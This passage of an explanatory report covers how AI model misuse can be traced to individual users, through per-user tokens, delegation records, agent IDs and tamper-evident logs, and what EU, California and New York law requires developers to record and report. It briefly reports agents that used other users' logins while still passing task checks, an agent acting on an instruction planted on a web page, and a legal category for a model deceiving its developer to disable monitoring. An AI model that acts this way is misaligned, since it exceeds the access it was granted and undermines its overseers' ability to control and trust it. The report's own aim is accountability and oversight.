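Binding would make much of the trade in stolen keys harder, since a token published by accident would be useless by itself. It would not help if the programmer published the private key in the same file, which is a good reason to keep that key in a security chip that won't export it. The short lifetime would also help. In the Fireworks breach, the intruder found working credentials in saved records, and most would already have expired if they had lasted only fifteen minutes.

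The signed statement is also useful evidence if the host keeps it. An outsider could check the signature months later, and the host could not have forged it without the worker's private key. But the signature does not cover the text of the request, which Fett and colleagues left out to keep the scheme simple. Requests to a model may all go to the same address by the same method, so a statement signed for a request for a poem could equally be attached to a request for malware. An investigator would still need the host's own log to see the text. The standard allows extra signed fields, so a host that wanted stronger evidence could require one containing a hash of the text.

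The main weakness is that the person with the device may be the one cheating. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs a batch of statements with future dates on a bank computer and copies them to another machine. A contractor could do the same for her friends, who could then attach any question they liked to the statements. To prevent this, the server can require each statement to include an unpredictable value that it has just issued, so nobody can prepare one in advance.

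Even then, she could run a small program on her laptop that forwards her friends' questions. Malicious software could forward other people's questions without her knowledge, because an intruder who controls the laptop can make the chip produce signatures without extracting the key. The record would still correctly identify the laptop, so an investigator would have a particular machine to examine, which may not be the case with a copied API key.

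### Naming the user and the software

A labelling firm's server opens its own connection to the host, so the host would receive a signature made with the server's key, not one from the worker's laptop. To pass on the worker's identity, the server has to obtain a new token that still names her.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes two ways to issue a token to software that acts for a user. In impersonation, the token names only the user, so the host can't distinguish the software from her. In delegation, the token names the user as its subject and the software in a field called "act", for actor. If the request has passed through several programs, the "act" fields are nested, with the current program outermost and the earliest one deepest. In one example, the subject is a user, the current actor is service16, and the earlier actor is service77.

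An investigator could then distinguish a question that a worker typed into the labelling tool from one that her software agent sent through it. With a shared key, the two look the same. When deciding whether to allow a request, the host should consider only the user and the current actor, because the standard treats earlier actors as background information.

The standard lets the authorisation server decide whether to issue a token that names both parties. It also doesn't link a new token to the one exchanged for it, so if the firm cancels a worker's login, a token obtained from that login may work until it expires. That is tolerable if the new token lasts a minute, as in one of Jones and colleagues' examples, but not if it lasts a month. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing standards give no consistent way to represent delegated actors, so companies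 rely on their own conventions. His draft would use separate fields for the registered program, the person who authorised the request and the software carrying it out. Without something like it, a host might receive an accurate record from one vendor and be unable to interpret another's.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding the user's own signature. In its system, an ordinary identity token describes the user, an agent token describes the software, and a delegation token signed by the user refers to both. The delegation token can also set an expiry time, limit what the agent may do and summarise its goal. The summary would give an investigator some evidence of purpose. If a worker authorised her agent to summarise ten reports and it scanned a network instead, the investigator could see the difference, although someone planning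 an attack would not write the attack down as the goal.

South and colleagues propose that users write these limits in plain language and that a model turn them into precise rules for the users to check. They warn that people who face too many approval requests stop reading them. If a worker signs rules she hasn't read, her signature is weaker evidence that she intended what the agent did.

Their design also creates a new privacy risk, because an identity provider such as Google would handle the logins for many services and could track what each person's agents did across all of them. South and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, or using credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. These measures add complexity to a system that already requires users to log in repeatedly.

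AI agents may create other agents, possibly at different companies. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly a single chat session. Each instance's ID would link to the instance that created it and to any that it creates. In the paper's example, an agent starts several sub-agents to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the call record, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could probably trace the network addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time.

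A user can break the chain by copying text by hand from one session into a new one, or by running the agents on her own computers. An attacker could also present another person's ID. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on such IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves, and advise against using an ID as the only evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) also notes that IDs can be stolen. Binding each ID to a cryptographic key would help, again except when a machine is compromised.

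Delegation records would also make it easier for a firm to withdraw one suspect's access without interrupting her colleagues' work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs in which an agent cannot pass on permissions it lacks. In one design, VERA, an administrator can cut a single link in the chain of delegation, and a shared agent stays available to anyone who has another valid route to it.

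### Agents that pick up the wrong login

All this assumes that the agent is using the right person's login. So and colleagues, whose stress test appeared in the first section, also measured how often an agent with a shared memory retrieves someone else's. They filled the memory with 763 successful logins from the 99 simulated users, one note per login, and had the agent retrieve the five notes that best matched its task. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, those notes included another user's login. The rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 versions of the memory and search method, and only dividing the memory by user eliminated the problem.

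Agents that saw another user's login in their notes rarely used it. An agent built on DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 never did so in 30 runs. But when the agents received only the top note, worded as the user's own record, the DeepSeek agent used the wrong person's account in 34 to 36 of 60 runs and the Sonnet agent in 19 of 30.

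Naming the login's owner was the most effective change to the wording. When So and colleagues compared notes that were identical except for the owner's name, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to one. This also worked when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just matching names with usernames. Position seemed to matter, though. With a different style of note, a tag at the end of the line reduced Sonnet's misuse only from 31 of 35 runs to 28. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins reduced it to 25.

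| What the agent's memory contained | DeepSeek Flash, runs with misuse | Claude Sonnet 5, runs with misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Another user's login, no owner named | 31 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| The same, with an instruction to use only the requester's logins | 13 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| A note of an earlier session that names the owner | 0 of 35 | 1 of 35 |
| A record that wrongly names the requester as owner | 32 of 35 | 30 of 35 |

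The last row shows that a false name is about as bad as none. The system therefore has to take the owner's name from an authenticated session, and an investigator shouldn't treat a name in an agent's memory as proof of whose login it was.

A firm that checked only whether tasks succeeded could miss such mix-ups. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official check while using another user's token. In 19 of the 28 such runs with call records, the agent had changed something in the other user's account. The agents seldom noticed the mix-ups either. After logging in as someone else, DeepSeek looked at the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs and Sonnet in 5 of 116.

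Delegation should help here if the agent can get a new token only by exchanging the current user's, because Bob's token can't be exchanged for one that names Alice. It would not help if the agent still had Alice's password and could log in as her. So and colleagues did not test this, since they left authorised delegation out of their study. They also used a single simulated environment, and most of their notes were built from templates. When the memory was already accurate, naming owners led agents to complete three to five fewer tasks per model.

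### Checking who the customer is

Even a perfect technical record is of little use if the account belongs to an invented company. Banks must verify who their clients are under "know your customer" rules, and Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. *Beyond Training*, which summarises their proposal, explains that such checks are harder to apply to the use of a finished model, because customers who train models are usually large, easy to identify and committed to a long job. A host that runs a finished model handles huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs, and monitoring these intrudes much more on users' privacy.

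OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect tried a limited version of this, checking only customers who want fewer restrictions on hacking-related work. OpenAI announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026), alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme is now part of a security product called Daybreak. Members must provide additional identification and describe their professional use, and may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

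Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly lets approved security professionals work with fewer interruptions from its classifiers. In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The programme is open to paying customers, including those who reach Claude through cloud platforms. Before that change, Anthropic required members to allow data retention, and told customers with zero retention to set up a separate workspace for this work. This condition is sensible because it leaves transcripts of the requests most likely to need investigating.

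These checks give an investigator a verified organisation and a stated purpose, both recorded before anything went wrong. If a member is approved to test its own network and then attacks a hospital, it can't easily claim the attack was the work it had applied to do.

The checks provide much less information about individuals. OpenAI's application form for organisations has headings for the organisation's identity, its relationship with OpenAI, its intended use and the contact who submits the form. None of the headings is for a list of the staff who will use the access, though OpenAI may ask for more information later. An organisation applies only once, through an administrator, and approval covers both the API and OpenAI's own apps. If the staff share one key, any of them could still have sent a given request. People who apply as individuals are easier to trace, because the account holder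 should be the person who was verified.

Verified access may also be granted to a product. NopSec, a security company whose platform uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, announced that Anthropic had approved the platform to bypass the default blocks on legitimate dual-use work. The announcement describes access for the platform rather than for named people, so Anthropic would presumably need NopSec's records to find out who made a particular request.

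Approval also makes harmful-looking requests harder to interpret, because security testers, like the red-teamers on the feedback platforms, are supposed to make them. This also makes an approved account more valuable to a thief. OpenAI does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and combines them with its other safeguards. For attribution, the most useful addition would be requiring approved organisations to give each staff member a separate login.

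### Logs that reveal later changes

A firm whose worker has misused a model might be tempted to edit its records before handing them over, or the worker might do it herself if she has access. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each entry in the log gets a code, calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. If *e* is an entry, *h* its code and H the hash function, a chain of three entries is

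*h*₁ = H(*e*₁), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, *e*₂), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, *e*₃).

The entries and codes below are invented, and the codes are much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Calculated from | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, worker 83 logs in | Entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:10, worker 83 sends request 551 | 7c1e and entry 2 | b902 |
| 3 | 14:12, worker 112 sends request 552 | b902 and entry 3 | 44da |

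If a forger changes "worker 83" to "worker 47" in entry 2, anyone who recalculates that entry's code gets, say, e6f0 instead of b902. The forger can replace the stored code with e6f0, but then entry 3 no longer produces 44da. With a good hash function, it is impractical to find a different entry 2 that still produces b902. Campbell and colleagues rely on the same property to link a token to a certificate.

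However, the forger could recalculate every code from entry 2 onwards to produce a new, consistent chain. To prevent this, the firm has to give the latest code to somebody outside its control, such as the host or an auditor. If the host received 44da at 14:15, a rewritten chain ending in any other code would expose the change. This check would not detect an edit made before 14:15, so frequent deposits are better.

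The codes need little storage. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte codes, so codes for all 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms would take about 4 gigabytes. The firm could also chain a hash of each question instead of the question itself. It could then delete the text on schedule without breaking the chain, and anyone with a copy of the question could later check it against the hash.

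A hash chain only shows that the entries have not changed since somebody deposited the code. If the labelling tool recorded the wrong worker, the chain would preserve the error. It also can't show an event that nobody recorded. During the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers recorded no flags on the feedback platforms, a hash chain of the flags would have passed every check.

To find omissions, an investigator needs a second record kept by someone other than the firm. If the host counted 5,000 requests from the firm on Tuesday and the firm's chain contains 4,998, two are missing from the chain, and the investigator can identify them from the host's request numbers. This works only if the firm and the host don't collude and both keep their records long enough. The comparison also can't reveal a request that went to a different host.

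### An invented example: the same request under two systems

This invented case varies the one in the first section. The 200 workers now all work for one labelling firm and reach the model through its server. The request for help with a break-in again arrives at 14:10. The table compares the records the firm and the host would have with a shared key and with individual tokens.

| | Shared key | Individual tokens with delegation |
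|---|---|---|
| Credential in the host's log | The firm's API key | A token that expires after 15 minutes |
| Person | Not recorded | Worker 83, a pseudonym |
| Software | Not recorded | The labelling tool and, before it, an agent on the worker's laptop |
| Device | The firm's server | The firm's server; the firm also has a signed statement from the worker's laptop |
| Task | Not recorded | Task 2290, testing a simulated network |
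| Workers who could have sent it | 200 | 1, if the records are accurate |
| Effect of cutting off access | All 200 stop work | Worker 83 stops work |

With individual tokens, worker 83 logs in at 14:02 with a password and a code from her phone, and the authorisation server gives her a token tied to her laptop's key. Her agent sends the question to the labelling tool with that token and a statement signed by the laptop. The tool checks both and exchanges her token for one addressed to the host. The new token lists her as the subject, the labelling tool as the current actor and her agent as the earlier actor. It is tied to the key of the firm's server, which connects to the host. The server then saves the host's request number with the signed statement.

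The host never receives the laptop's signature in this arrangement, so it has to trust whoever runs the authorisation server. If the firm runs the server, a dishonest manager could issue a token in any worker's name. The developer or an independent provider could run it instead, or the firm could forward the laptop's signed statement with each request. Forwarding the statement would make it harder for a manager to blame another worker, because the manager would need a signature from that worker's laptop.

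The investigator now has one name within minutes, and a task to compare with the request. Worker 83 was assigned to test a simulated network, but the request named a real company. That is a strong reason to question her, though there are innocent explanations. She may have lent a colleague her login or left her laptop unlocked. Somebody may have taken over the laptop after she logged in. Her agent may have read an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page. She may also have typed the request herself because a supervisor or a criminal had threatened her, which would leave the same record as if she had acted willingly.

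These explanations are more likely in cases of misuse than in ordinary work, because people who plan to do harm have a reason to use someone else's session. Imagine that somebody other than the named worker is using 1% of sessions, and that such a session is 20 times as likely to involve misuse. The share of misuse cases in which the record names the wrong person is then

(0.01 × 20) / (0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 17%.

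With these made-up numbers, the system would be right about 99% of sessions but wrong about one misuse case in six. So a firm that has tested its logins on ordinary traffic shouldn't assume they are equally reliable in an investigation. Before accusing worker 83, the firm should examine the laptop for malicious software, check whether she was in the building, and read the agent's instructions and whatever the agent had read just before 14:10. It should also let her see the records and explain them.

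### Surveillance, confidentiality and cost

A log of every request under a worker's name is also a detailed record of her day. Her employer could use it to measure how fast she works and how long she stops for lunch, or to find out whether she asked the model about joining a union. Labelling platforms almost certainly record some of this already to pay people. Individual tokens would add a precise time for each request and might also let the host and the developer see this information.

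Pseudonyms reduce the second problem. Jones and colleagues allow a token to identify a user by a pseudonym, so the host could see "worker 83" while the firm keeps the list of names. Chan and colleagues caution that the times and details of someone's activity can still identify her, that there may be pressure to attach more information to an ID, and that a government could force a company to reveal who is behind one. The firm's list would also be unavailable or false if the firm was at fault. To guard against this, the firm could deposit a sealed copy with an independent party, which would open it only for a documented investigation and only for the pseudonym in question. This would protect workers better than sending their names to every host, though they would have to trust one more organisation.

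Individual tokens can expose a customer's confidential information. Even without names, they would let a host see how many people a firm employs, when they work and what they spend their time on. The summary of the agent's goal that South and colleagues suggest including could reveal that a law firm is preparing a merger. The firm can avoid most of this disclosure by sending the host only a task number and keeping the description itself. The investigator would then have to ask for the description, which is slower but seems worth it to protect confidentiality.

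Most of the expense would come from changing how people log in, because the cryptography itself is cheap. If the new system added a minute a day for each worker, 200 workers would together lose a little over three hours a day, and the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms would lose more than 800. Many of those people may work from home on their own computers, some of which may lack a suitable security chip. Vendors would also have to replace lost devices, and programmers would have to rewrite tools that expect one fixed key.

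These burdens are hard to justify for people who use a model to tidy up spreadsheets. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AI systems could have a large effect on the world, and individual credentials should probably start in similar places. The clearest candidates are restricted models such as Mythos, accounts with reduced safeguards, and red-teaming projects. Firms that can't manage bound tokens could at least give each worker a separate ordinary key. Anyone who copied a key could still use it, but separate keys would reduce the initial list from 200 names to one and let the firm revoke one key without interrupting everyone else's work.

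## What the law requires to be recorded and reported

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the EU, California and New York do not require a host to record which person sent a request to a general-purpose model. A firm that gives each worker a separate credential does so by choice or because a customer insists. The laws do require developers to report some incidents, but in most cases only after serious harm.

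| Law and status | Who has the duty | What they keep or report | Period or deadline | Recipient | Are vendors covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26: apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Companies that supply or use high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least six months | Authorities, on request | Only if they supply or use such a system |
| EU AI Act, Article 55: in force | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office | No |
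| California's SB 53: in force | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | No |
| New York's RAISE Act: applies from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services, plus a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
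| US cloud customer rule: proposed in 2024 | Cloud companies and their resellers | Identities of foreign customers, and some AI training by them | Not in force | Department of Commerce, for the training reports | Resellers only |

### Logs of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records are meant to help the company that puts a system on the market (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer") spot risks and monitor how the system works.

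Article 12 sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, *Article 12*, lists the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Even in these logs, the person recorded as verifying a match may not be the one who ran the search.

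Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains that deployers must also report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its most capable models for 30 days, much less than six months, but an Article 12 log need not contain a transcript.

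These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. A general-purpose model behind an API is not high-risk by itself, so the rules will probably not cover most traffic from data-labelling firms even after those dates.

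The amended Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The agreement must specify what information and technical access the provider will get. It would also be a good place to require the supplier to hand over its logs after an incident.

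### Serious incidents and general-purpose models

Article 55 covers developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Since August 2025, these developers have had to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

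- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the law, sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident. A developer has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The report should describe the chain of events and the model's part in them, but the Code doesn't list the user's identity among the details to include. Signatories also agree to keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years, though this helps with attribution only if they collected the relevant logs before the host deleted them.

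*Beyond Training* surveyed a wider set of EU, US and UK rules, all of which depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. It, too, found none that attached a duty to the model's later use.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

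- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain conduct by a model
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

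Only the last category does not require harm. Lawmakers narrowed some of the bill's original categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the final law did not cover OpenAI's Hugging Face intrusion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

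The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses the same four categories almost word for word. The governor signed it in March 2026. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's and runs from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred.

An earlier version of the New York bill, State Senate bill S. 6953-A, would have covered borrowed or stolen access much better. It listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident if the use gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. It also protected contractors who worked on such risks if they reported a danger. California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would normally exclude a labelling firm's workers.

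Both states' rules could still change. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop safety regulations, and on 18 November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards. In New York, the new office may require further information after a critical safety incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, 2026). It could use this power to ask which credential and which vendor were involved.

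### Identifying foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* explains that the rule would also cover resellers, including foreign ones. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* adds that companies would have to confirm who ultimately owns a customer. This check could expose fake companies that open fraudulent accounts. In the AGORA database of AI policies, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

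The rule would be of limited use for attribution even if it became law. It covers customers who rent computing power to run their own software, so it would probably not cover a company that only sends requests to a finished model. It would also require identity checks only on the customer and its owners, not on the staff who share the customer's key.

### A restricted model and a key nobody gave them

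Suppose that contractors use a restricted model through a key they were not given, take no weights, and cause no known injury. This is roughly what happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

SB 53 would not require a report. The contractors' requests made the host run the model's weights, but the contractors received only the model's answers, which hardly counts as access to the weights. Even if it did, the incident would not qualify, because nobody was hurt. The fourth category doesn't apply either, because the model did not deceive the developer, though the contractors may have. The result would be the same under New York's law, which had not yet taken effect.

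The EU rules are less clear. The facts do not meet the Act's definition of a serious incident, because no listed harm followed. But the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, and a developer could reasonably treat weeks of unauthorised access to its most dangerous model as one. The developer could also argue that the breach was not serious because it exposed no weights or customer data, and might add that a preview open to a few dozen organisations was not yet on the EU market. A cautious signatory would report the breach, but it is doubtful that the rules require it.

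The answers change if the facts do:

| Facts | California, and New York from January 2027 | EU, for a developer that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors use the key, with no known harm | No report | Arguable |
| They also copy the weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within five days |
| One of them uses the model's advice to poison somebody, who dies | Probably no report | Probably a report within ten days |
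| The model deceives its developer to disable monitoring outside a test, and catastrophic risk rises | Report | Depends on what harm follows |

The second row is the hardest to defend. Stolen weights can be copied indefinitely, and a state that learned of the theft only after somebody was hurt would be too late to help contain it. The 24-hour rule has a similar weakness because it applies only when a critical safety incident threatens lives. A developer that found contractors planning an attack might have no such incident to report until somebody was hurt, although it could still call the police.

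None of the required reports would have to identify the users. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same information. Leaving names out of the first report is sensible, because a developer with 72 hours to file might otherwise name the holder of a stolen credential. But an amended report is optional in both states, so the developer need not add the names later.

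New York's governor acknowledged in a signing memo that developers may not have the evidence. If an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's report could describe the limits of its own knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The reporting section as enacted does not include this allowance. The Act lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, but it doesn't require a vendor to keep the records that would show who was responsible.

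Breach-notification laws would not fill the gap. California's law applies when somebody acquires personal data without permission, according to LexBlog's *California Amends Breach Notification Statute* (2025). A contractor who has a model build a website acquires no such data. If the key also gave access to other customers' conversations, the law might require a notice to those customers, but the notice would not have to name the contractor.

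California requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a developer could break the law without having a reportable incident. If a developer promised controls in its framework but did not apply them to its contractors, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only after learning of the failure.

### Getting another company's logs

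When no reporting duty applies, a developer's best way to get evidence from a vendor is usually through their contract. An audit clause lets the developer inspect the vendor's records, and a notification clause requires the vendor to report suspected misuse by a deadline. To support attribution, the contract should also specify how long the vendor keeps records of logins, rosters and project assignments, and require the vendor to stop deleting them when the developer asks. The vendor needs matching terms with its subcontractors, because the developer has no contract with them. A victim usually has no contract with the vendor or the host either.

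A contract also can't make a dishonest vendor hand over its records promptly. The developer can sue, but it may receive damages long after the evidence has gone.

In the United States, the police can ask a communications provider to preserve its existing records. The Stored Communications Act requires the provider to keep them for 90 days, and the government can renew the request for another 90. The police still need a subpoena or a warrant to see the records. This process applies to AI hosts only if the Act covers them, as Pfefferkorn argues.

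A private company cannot use that procedure. It can send a letter asking a host to preserve data, but a host that is not part of the dispute may be free to ignore it. If the company sues, it can ask the court for subpoenas, as Microsoft did to identify the people behind stolen Azure keys. If the Stored Communications Act applies, a civil subpoena can obtain account records from the host but not the text of conversations, which the company would have to seek from the account holder. A subpoena can also obtain a labelling firm's rosters and payroll, because they are ordinary business records.

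Logs can easily expire during these steps. Suppose misuse begins on 1 March, the developer discovers it on 25 March, and a separate host deletes transcripts after 30 days. Even if SB 53 applied, the report would not be due until 9 April. By then the host would have deleted everything from before 10 March, and neither state's law requires anyone to stop the deletion. Microsoft sued nearly five months after it discovered the misuse in its case. By that point, a host with a 30-day limit would have deleted every transcript from before the discovery.

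A court cannot order a host to produce text it no longer has. If a party to a federal lawsuit should have expected the case and lost electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, the judge can order measures to remedy the harm to its opponent. The judge can also tell a jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A host that deleted text on its normal schedule before anybody contacted it has usually done nothing wrong.

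A court order early in a case can override that schedule. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and affected a great many people who had nothing to do with the case. It did not cover API customers with zero data retention, whose text OpenAI had never stored.

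### Limits under EU data protection law

A transcript or request log that relates to an identifiable person is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR still applies under the amended AI Act, and data protection law overrides the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems where the two conflict. A company must have a lawful reason to keep the data, collect no more than it needs for its purpose, and delete the data when that purpose no longer requires it.

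The GDPR does not set a fixed number of days for keeping records of model use. Preventing misuse can be a lawful reason to keep them, but the company has to weigh it against the interests of the people in the data. A request log without text is therefore easier to justify keeping for a year than full transcripts, which may describe a stranger's illness or accuse somebody of a crime. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health and about crime. The company also has to tell its workers in advance that it keeps such records and why.

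The same principles limit what a vendor can hand over. In the invented case of 200 workers sharing one key, a developer that received every roster and login would learn about 199 people who had done nothing wrong. The firms could instead compare the records themselves and disclose only the matching entries. If a firm is under suspicion, an independent investigator could make the comparison.

Pseudonyms help, but they do not always take data outside the GDPR. "Worker 83" is still personal data for the firm that has the list of names. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that such data might not be personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the individual. A host could therefore have fewer obligations than the firm, at least until the firm gives it the name.

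If a firm handles personal data on a developer's behalf, the GDPR requires their contract to allow audits, so the developer may already have a right of inspection. Sending the data to a developer in the United States needs a further legal basis, and an American court order is not enough by itself. A worker under investigation cannot use the GDPR's right to erasure to have the evidence deleted, because that right does not cover data needed for legal claims.
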